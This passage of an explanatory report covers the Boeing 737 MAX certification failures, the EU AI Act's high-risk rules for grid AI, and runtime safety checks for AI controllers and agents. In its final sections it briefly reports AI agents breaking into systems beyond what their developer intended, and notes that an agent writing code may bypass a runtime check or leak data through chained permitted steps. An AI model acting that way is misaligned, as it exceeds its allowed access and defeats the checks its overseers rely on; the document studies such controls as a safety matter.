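| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Up to 59 degrees | 4 | The crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already pitched down; 157 people died |

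On the first flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed some of the warnings but did not mention that the crew had used the cutout switches, so the next day's crew did not learn that this had saved the aircraft.

The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the controls even after using the switches. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power, perhaps to use the electric controls. MCAS then pushed the nose down for the last time.

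### What Boeing told the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturers. Boeing employees called authorised representatives judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules. This stops short of the self-assessment that the EU's AI Act allows for many AI systems. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

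Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look minor. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, the discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and an authorised representative agreed to the plan.

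According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser and let it act at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved this did not know about the redesign. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the two steps. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the stronger version. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

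The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report in severe language, but they relied largely on Boeing's own emails and presentations. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the FAA's knowledge, finding that the agency had followed its process but did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash (Department of Transportation OIG, 2021).

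### The assumption about pilots

Boeing had to rate how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake, and it chose "major", the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The grade determined how strict the design requirements would be. Boeing based it on the assumption that pilots would easily notice the unwanted movement, correct it at once without exceptional skill, and follow the standard procedure if it continued.

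FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them on all its models. To check the rating, Boeing had pilots in a simulator respond to a stabiliser that moved as MCAS would move it. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might set MCAS off, so these pilots had only the stabiliser movement to deal with. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

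Boeing also had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond than the four seconds FAA guidance assumed. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command, long enough for the whole first command to run, and called the result "catastrophic". The test result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing gave it to the FAA, and Boeing was not required to.

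Boeing employees had noticed the other weaknesses too. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After a test flight in 2016, an engineer asked whether its repeated commands were a safety problem, but colleagues dismissed that concern. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard rating in a simulator, but it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

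The pilots provided the human oversight in this design. They had the means to stop MCAS but did not know it existed. A warning light meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

### Between the two crashes

| Date | Days after the first crash | What happened |
|---|---|---|
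| 6 November 2018 | 8 | Boeing sends pilots a bulletin on faulty angle-of-attack readings |
| 7 November 2018 | 9 | The FAA issues an emergency directive |
| 10 November 2018 | 12 | Boeing describes MCAS by name in a message to airlines |
| 11 December 2018 | 43 | An FAA review board considers an estimate of future crashes |
| 8 February 2019 | 102 | A draft FAA review of MCAS finds no breach of the rules |
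| 10 March 2019 | 132 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes |
| 13 March 2019 | 135 | The FAA grounds the MAX |

Review was quick at first, and within nine days the FAA had connected the crash to a faulty sensor and ordered a change to the flight manual. The directive told pilots to expect repeated nose-down commands, turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. It did not name MCAS, although an earlier draft had. The remedy still relied on pilots reacting correctly under pressure, the same assumption that had failed in the crash.

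In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, so the risk for the few months until July was much smaller than the total of fifteen crashes suggests. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months would add up to about 270 aircraft-years, with a roughly 3% chance of another crash. An official might have thought that acceptable for a short time, though it amounts to about five expected deaths.

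But the estimate also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly, and the first crash had given the FAA more reason to doubt this assumption than any other. Of the two crews that had faced the failure by then, one had crashed and the other had recovered with a third pilot's help. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give 1.4 expected crashes before July instead of 0.03, so the decision to keep flying depended on this assumption.

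After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. An FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the agency's standard, but according to the inspector general's 2023 report, quoted by Airliner Watch (2023), nobody completed it or put it through management review because detailed flight data were lacking. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* describes this as overruling the engineers, while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes it as a delay to obtain better data. In either case, the FAA let the MAX keep flying by default and required evidence before grounding it.

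### Redesign, new law and prosecution

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. Boeing also made extensive changes to the flight-control computer. The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Senate Commerce Committee staff, drawing on whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification.

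In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limits delegation and strengthens oversight of the manufacturers' representatives. The law gave the FAA 60 days to issue a policy on appeals against its certification decisions, but the final policy took effect on 1 January 2023, about two years after the law passed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA also accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to complete them by 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2021).

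The criminal case took much longer and ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws for three years. Two days before that term ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by the lawyer for some of the victims' families.

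Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025 prosecutors replaced it with a deal that required no plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters story, lists the terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor thought the new deal did not serve the public interest but ruled that he had no authority to block it, and he dismissed the charge in November 2025. An appeals court refused to revive the case on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026), and in May it declined to rehear the appeals (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

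Compensation lawsuits were still reaching juries in August 2026, more than seven years after the Ethiopian crash, when an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

The charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not the design of MCAS. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, so the FAA had no clear breach in the design to punish. Approval can therefore protect a company even when the approved design is dangerous.

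### A weak approval or an untestable assumption

The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that the regulatory system needed repair because a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months under it. In a 2020 statement published by the transport trade journal AJOT, the committee's senior Republicans instead stressed that the FAA had followed its process and had based its decisions on assumptions that now needed re-evaluation.

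The Democrats' reading explains most of what went wrong with the design. Boeing staff had identified the single sensor, the repeated commands and the slow response before the MAX carried passengers. An independent reviewer with the same documents could have demanded a second sensor without waiting for a crash. The case for control in advance is stronger here than in South Australia, where nobody involved in the approvals knew how the turbines counted voltage dips.

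Less delegation might not have removed the assumption about pilots, however, because it was in the FAA's own guidance. An FAA engineer who followed that guidance could also have accepted the "major" rating. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that there was no good method for estimating human error in a particular design.

But Boeing could have tested the assumption without a crash by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator, with all the alarms that follow, and timing a range of ordinary airline pilots. The NTSB recommended much of this in its seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert that may accompany a failure and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking how pilots respond. Such tests would still miss some things, since pilots in a simulator expect trouble and know they will survive it.

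Because no approval process will catch every error, regulators also need to decide beforehand what happens after the first failure. Relay owners can learn from repeated small mistakes, but each MCAS error could kill everyone on board. Grounding an aircraft type is easier than shutting down a power grid because airlines can use other aircraft, though it costs them and their passengers a lot. Short of grounding the MAX, the FAA could have named MCAS in its directive or required simulator training.

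The FAA acted much faster after the Alaska Airlines accident in January 2024, which killed nobody. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours and several weeks later approved the inspections that allowed them to return. That choice was easier because inspectors can check whether a panel is properly attached, while MCAS needed a redesign.

The same choice has come up again with a device in the MAX's engines that can let smoke into the cockpit. Boeing has kept delivering aircraft while a permanent fix is pending, so the number needing the fix keeps growing. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the inspector general has urged the FAA to warn pilots in the meantime and make sure airlines train them for smoke. The pilots' training simulators did not reproduce the smoke.

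## The European Union's AI Act and safety components of infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets conditions that certain AI systems must meet before anyone uses them. A company that makes an AI system to protect a power grid will check its own compliance, and no authority has to approve the result, whereas a regulator had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX before it could carry passengers. The Act's duties apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027.

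Unlike NERC's standards, which bind the power company, the AI Act puts most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The company that uses the system, called the deployer, has fewer duties. A grid operator that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems includes AI meant to serve as safety components in running electricity, gas, water and heating supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure (Annex III, point 2).

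Most of the machines that acted in the earlier cases would fall outside the Act because they do not meet its definition of AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A relay with a fixed reach and a wind turbine that counts voltage dips both follow such rules.

The newest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The Commission aimed to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to the Commission's volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification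 on high-risk AI* (2026).

Under the draft, a system falls into the category only if it is a safety component, serves one of the listed sectors, and is used by an organisation that a national government has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that the same system therefore falls outside the category when an operator without that status uses it. An operator with the status need not tell its supplier, since it can write the Act's requirements into the purchase contract.

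The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Protecting a site's perimeter with cameras, radar or drones; detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage; checking photographs of newly installed meters |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
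| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrolling a plant with robots that can only detect problems |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; spotting heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres | Predicting network load; handling support tickets |

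The category also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity, as well as safety components in nuclear energy production, although it may include the electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

Some of these distinctions are hard to follow. The Commission counts anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical grid functions. But it excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because that system only enriches the operator's decisions. A supplier could describe the same product either way. Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission says that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk.

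### What "safety component" means

The European Commission accepts a system as a safety component of infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It might do this by detecting a dangerous situation or an urgent need for maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, reducing the consequences of harm, or supervising another safety system. A system that only supports staff, provides information or improves efficiency does not qualify.

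The Act's definition of a safety component changed in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines it as a component that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The regulation excludes systems used only for purposes such as optimisation and convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the same two criteria, one based on purpose and one on consequences, and notes that the second can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

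The draft's chapter on infrastructure leaves little room to classify a system as a safety component because of the consequences of its failure. One example is an AI system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market participants and affect grid stability, but excludes the system because it sees no direct link to harm. Under the wording adopted in July, it would be better to ask whether a bad forecast could endanger people. The final guidelines could settle this.

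### One system under the rules

Suppose, with invented figures, that two transformers at a substation supply 100 MW of demand, and each can carry 60 MW continuously. If one fails, the other is overloaded, and its relay will soon disconnect it and black out every customer. An AI system prevents this by disconnecting at least 40 MW of customers within a second. It uses a forecast of each neighbourhood's demand to choose which ones to disconnect.

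The system closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of a safety function, an AI system that triggers a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. But the Commission also takes backup systems into account, and the relay already protects the transformer. The provider could argue that its product only improves service by keeping more customers connected. The counter-argument is that a wrong disconnection could cut power to a hospital or to somebody on a ventilator at home, so a failure would endanger health. The provider makes the first judgement and would be wise to treat the system as high-risk.

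Its main duties before the system goes into use would then be:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider has to identify the foreseeable risks and reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. A faulty current sensor is an obvious risk here.
- Testing (Article 9): tests must use measures and thresholds set beforehand, such as the highest acceptable rate of unnecessary disconnections.
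- Data (Article 10): the training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Transformer failures are rare, so much of the data would probably come from simulations.
- Logging (Article 12): the system must record events automatically.
- Human oversight (Article 14): people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Accuracy and robustness (Article 15): the system must withstand errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans.

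The provider must also have a quality management system and technical documentation that lets an authority check all this.

Article 25 requires a provider and the companies that supply its AI models or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments strengthened this duty, and suppliers can now be fined for breaching it. The duty does not cover most free and open-source components. Such a duty would have been useful in South Australia, where wind farm owners did not know what the turbine manufacturers had installed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, identify the same weakness in AI supply chains, where companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves.

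### The provider checks itself

Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment. For infrastructure, it does this through "internal control", checking its own quality management system, documentation and design process against the Act. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE marking and registers the system. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor. Unlike providers that assess themselves under the Act, Boeing's representatives acted on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA could take the work back.

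The Act's recitals justify self-assessment on the grounds that outside certifiers have limited experience with these systems, and describe it as suitable for an initial phase. Providers also know their systems best, which is Shavell's argument for relying on firms. But a provider that has overlooked a danger in its design is likely to overlook it again in the assessment. Knight Capital's own review, for example, missed the router that later failed.

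Technical standards would turn phrases such as "appropriate level of robustness" into specific tests, but the EU's standards bodies are late in producing them. A buyer can also insist on an independent test, and a large grid operator is probably well placed to run one. The Act does not require the buyer or the seller to arrange such a test.

### After the system is in use

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be too short, since CNMC, for example, opened its first penalty cases almost a year after the Iberian blackout. An operator would normally save its logs after a major blackout, but might not have kept those from a minor mistaken disconnection months earlier that would have shown the same fault. The Act also does not set how often a grid system must take readings, and a log with one entry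 per second would be nearly useless for reviewing a decision that takes less than a second.

The provider must also collect and analyse data on how its systems perform in use. The Commission must publish guidance on this, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Deployers must monitor the system and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents.

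Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the national authority. They run from the moment the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property | 15 days |

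A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. That rule preserves evidence, and in the substation it might mean switching the AI system off instead of patching it. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

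Two days is much less than the 120 days that a North American owner has to review a relay operation. But the North American standard covers every operation, however small, while the two-day deadline applies only to an "irreversible" disruption. Spain had its power back within 16 hours, so a provider might argue that even such a blackout did not qualify and that the longer deadlines applied. An unnecessary disconnection of 40 MW for half an hour might never have to be reported, although relay owners learn most from small errors of this sort.

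National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections, and have a system withdrawn from the market. The EU's central AI Office normally supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, but the European Parliament and Council excluded infrastructure from its supervision. A company that sold a grid system in all 27 member states could therefore face 27 sets of authorities. Each authority may know its own country's grid well, but a fault that one finds could matter to all the others.

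The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap supplier with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. Losing the substation's 100 MW for a day would cost €24 million at €10,000 per megawatt-hour.

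### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them by 16 months for infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council explained that both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that lawmakers dropped a proposal to tie the new date to the standards, so the duties will begin then whether or not the standards are ready.

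Member states should have designated their authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost seven months later, Ireland wanted lawmakers to consider a German suggestion for more time to settle national supervisory structures, or a pause before legal action against late countries, according to comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026). The final amendments did not change the deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm blog post from July, explains that the authorities' enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 but can in practice be used only where a country has set up its authority. Even a fully staffed authority will have no high-risk duties to enforce against a grid system until December 2027.

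Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of a model was sold, so a supplier that lawfully sells one substation system in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. This gives the supplier a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but that deadline may not cover systems meant for privately owned grid companies.

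EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, condemns the amendments in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) as deregulation presented as technical simplification, and objects that lawmakers reopened key parts of the Act before they had started to apply. The lack of standards was a problem for companies that have to assess themselves, but a delay alone would have dealt with it. The exemption for later units of an old model goes further than that problem required.

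### Article 14 when nobody can intervene

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. It lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the substation, the AI system acts within a second, so they can do some of these things only before or after it acts:

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the substation |
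|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Possible between events, using test results and logs |
| Guard against relying on it too much | Possible when deciding whether to keep it switched on |
| Interpret its output correctly | Possible only after customers have lost power |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Staff can switch it off beforehand or reconnect customers afterwards |
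| Stop it safely with a button or similar procedure | Possible only before its next action |

On one reading, this is enough. Article 14 covers oversight of a system during the period when it is in use, not approval of each decision. It lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, and the recitals mention operational constraints that the system cannot override. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also read the Act as allowing fully automated operation. For the substation, the provider could fit a separate, simple device that prevents the AI system from disconnecting more than 50 MW or the line to the hospital. The provider would also have to decide what a safe stop means. If the AI system is switched off, the relay still protects the transformer but may black out all 100 MW.

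The objection is that this is oversight in name only. The pilots of the 737 MAX and the staff at Knight Capital also had ways to stop the machine, but a stop button is of little use to people who do not understand what the machine is doing or have no rule for when to press it. Reed and colleagues argue more broadly that regulation is based on the assumption that the people it holds responsible can foresee and control risks, and that autonomous AI weakens both abilities. They conclude that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing risk. They also observe that regulators of AI that controls physical processes, such as self-driving vehicles, tend to rely on testing and certification before use. The AI Act requires such testing for grid systems, but not outside certification.

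The objection is stronger when many sites use the same model. If 50 substations did and the model misread the same disturbance, each might disconnect 40 MW. The grid would lose 2,000 MW of demand in a second, more than Virginia's data centres dropped in 2024. Every unit would have stayed within its own limit, and nobody could have stopped all 50 in time. Article 15 requires systems to be resilient to faults that arise from interaction with other systems, but a provider may not know what else is installed nearby, and only a grid operator could limit the total load disconnected.

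The first reading is probably the better account of the law, since the alternative would ban automation in situations where people are too slow. But whether the oversight is effective depends on details that Article 14 leaves to the provider and the deployer. For example, a limit enforced by a separate device still works when the model is wrong, while one inside the model may fail along with it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They would also need a written rule for when to switch the system off and a practice of reviewing each disconnection, neither of which the Act spells out.

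### Matching autonomy to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen, two researchers at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, propose choosing the kind of oversight separately for each task. They describe four modes and expect one system to use several of them, or to switch between them. Applied to the substation, their scheme might look like this:

| Mode | The person's role | In the substation |
|---|---|---|
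| Fully automated | None in routine operation; the system acts within preset safety limits | Disconnecting customers within a second |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Monitoring the system on ordinary days |
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action before it happens | Reconnecting customers |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Choosing the 50 MW limit and the protected lines, and taking charge in a major emergency |

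The scheme uses human judgement when there is time for it. Restoring power is a good example, because it takes minutes or hours and a mistake can start a new disturbance.

The fully automated mode is the hardest to defend. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it for preventing cascading electrical failures, where people physically cannot respond in time, yet they also warn that AI handles cascades poorly because these go beyond the conditions covered in its training. They would therefore require the system's design and safeguards to assure its safety, and they cite an international technical report on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI. In the substation, those would be the relay and the 50 MW limit. Sharma and Pursiainen also infer from technical standards that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back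 control in time. Nobody at the substation could interrupt the system or take back control during the critical second.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test any of this on a working grid. It also does not settle who should check that the safeguards are good enough, a task the Act gives to the provider.

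## AI controllers and agents: checking each action, or answering for it later

The 50 MW limit on the substation's AI system blocks every larger disconnection, including any that would help. A runtime check can be more selective, because it predicts what each proposed action would do and blocks only the dangerous ones. Researchers have tried this on simulated power grids. Several writers propose similar checks for AI agents, which act mainly on computer systems. In 2026, such agents broke into systems that their developer had never meant them to enter.

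### A safety shield for a grid controller

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a runtime check on a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The controller relieves congestion, mainly by switching lines so that power takes other routes. A reward can make dangerous actions unlikely but cannot rule them out, especially in conditions that were absent from the controller's training.

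Malik therefore placed a separate program, the safety shield, between the controller and the grid. The shield does not learn. For each proposed action, it simulates the grid one step ahead and works out how heavily each line would be loaded, as a share of the most it can safely carry. The action goes ahead only if

max ρ(f(s, a)) ≤ 1

Here, s is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and max ρ is the loading of the most heavily loaded line. If the action fails this check, the shield searches a small set of prepared alternatives, discards those that also fail, and chooses the one that needs the fewest changes to the proposal.

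Suppose three parallel lines carry 240 MW from a power plant to a city, and each can safely carry 100 MW. Line A has the lowest impedance, so it carries half the power, while B and C carry a quarter each. A is therefore overloaded at 120 MW, and the controller proposes to disconnect it.

| Action | Line A | Line B | Line C | Passes? | Changes from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect A (the proposal) | Off | 120% | 120% | No | None |
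| Do nothing | 120% | 60% | 60% | No | 1 |
| Disconnect B instead | 160% | Off | 80% | No | 2 |
| Disconnect A and cut the plant's output by 60 MW | Off | 90% | 90% | Yes | 1 |
| Keep A and cut the plant's output by 60 MW | 90% | 45% | 45% | Yes | 2 |

Two alternatives pass, and the shield picks the one that still disconnects A because it makes only one change to the proposal. The safe action closest to the proposal is not always the safest, and here keeping A in service would be safer. If line B failed next, C would have to carry all 180 MW with A off, but with A on, C would carry 60 MW and A the other 120.

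### What the shield achieved

Malik trained the controllers on a small simulated grid and ran each test for 200 steps or until the grid collapsed. The tests compared a plain controller with a two-level one, whose upper level chooses among a restricted set of broad actions. In the stress test, Malik forced a line out of service and averaged the results of 20 runs. Malik also moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them.

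| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line forced out | Plain | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Plain, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

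In the stress test, the shield tripled the plain controller's survival, but the average peak loading still exceeded the limit. A simpler shield described in an appendix may show why. It has a limit of 98% and replaces a blocked action with doing nothing, which leaves A at 120% in the three-line example. A shield like this can keep a controller from making an overload worse, but it cannot remove an existing one.

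The two-level controller did much better, but the shield blocked only one action in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from better proposals. Malik reports no stress test of the two-level controller without the shield, which would have settled this. On the larger grid every version survived, and the plain controller did about as well without a shield as the full system did with one. A shield also doesn't make up for a poor controller. On the small grid without a forced outage, a controller that chose actions at random, filtered for safety, survived 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for the plain controller without a shield.

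These results come only from simulation, and the shield predicted the grid's response with the simulator's own model. A real operator's model is less accurate. AEMO's models of the South Australian wind farms left out the counting function that shut the turbines down, so a shield relying on those models would have approved actions on the assumption that the turbines would stay connected. A shield also checks only for the dangers its designer included. Malik's rule limits line loading, but Spain's 2025 cascade came from high voltage on lightly loaded lines.

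The check also takes time. In the experiment it added little to the time taken to simulate the grid, but Malik accepts that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the full model. That may be feasible for rerouting power, where the controller has some time to choose, but it is much harder for a relay that must clear a short circuit in less than a tenth of a second. Looking further ahead would catch overloads that develop slowly, but the check would take longer.

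*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally against relying on a filter added afterwards. It proposes building physical limits into how the system generates decisions and stress-testing it against the worst plausible conditions, since rare events cause most of the harm in a power grid. It also calls for continuous monitoring and a fallback. The proposal is a research agenda, so for now a filter is easier to add to an existing controller.

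### Judging an agent's actions before or after

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that receives a task in ordinary language and chooses its own series of actions, such as searching a database, running code or sending email. It may take different steps each time it does the same task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a sequence of steps can be a breach even when no single step is wrong. For example, an agent with permission to read a confidential database and send email can leak the data by reading it and then emailing it.

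They propose a check that takes account of everything the agent has done so far in the task. For each rule, it estimates the probability, p, that the next action would break it, and then combines the estimates into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an agent at a power company has read network plans rated 3 on a sensitivity scale of 4, and proposes to email a contractor. Under a rule against leaks, the risk is 3/4, or 0.75. If a rule against overlong tasks gives a risk of 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. The company could block the email or ask a person to approve it. It also has to decide how much risk to accept, because blocking every action would prevent all breaches but also stop all useful work.

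Kaptein and colleagues regard the timing of the check as the most important design decision. Checking an action before it executes can prevent a breach, while checking the logs afterwards can only detect and record one. Operators can still use the findings from the logs to decide whether the agent may start its next task. Sometimes only a later review is possible, for instance when a company rents an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intercept actions.

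Checking actions in advance works only if every action has to pass through the check. Kaptein and colleagues call this an unproven assumption about the system's design, since an agent that can write code may be able to write a program that bypasses the check.

Requiring human approval does not remove the difficulty. A large group of agents can request more approvals than people can meaningfully review, and the breach may already have happened by the time a request arrives. A rule that somebody must approve an action does not specify what that person needs to know or how long they have to decide, and neither does Article 14 of the AI Act.

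### Which actions suit a runtime check

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a four-part test. A rule is a strong candidate for a runtime check only when:

- the check can observe the event before it happens;
- the rule is definite enough for a machine to apply;
- the people running the system can tolerate the interruption;
- review afterwards would come too late.

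Koch's example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule that it may order only from approved suppliers passes easily, and so does a rule that a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. A requirement that it rank suppliers fairly does not pass, because fairness calls for judgement, so Koch leaves it to careful design, periodic audits and human review.

The test also helps to sort the cases described earlier:

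| Action | Observable beforehand? | Definite rule? | Interruption tolerable? | Later review too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broker's router sends an order | Yes | Yes, a capital limit | Yes, the broker can try again | Yes, at Knight's rate of about $2.5 million a second |
| An AI controller switches a line | Yes, if the grid model is right | Yes, a loading limit | Usually, though doing nothing may leave an overload | Yes |
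| A relay trips a line during a short circuit | Yes | Yes | No, a delay could destroy equipment | Not usually, since one wrong trip rarely does much harm |
| A trader looks for a loophole in the bidding rules | Partly | No | Yes | Not always, since the trader can repay money |

A relay does not meet the third condition, so engineers put the effort into its settings instead. A market regulator still needs the power to investigate because the trader does not meet the second condition.

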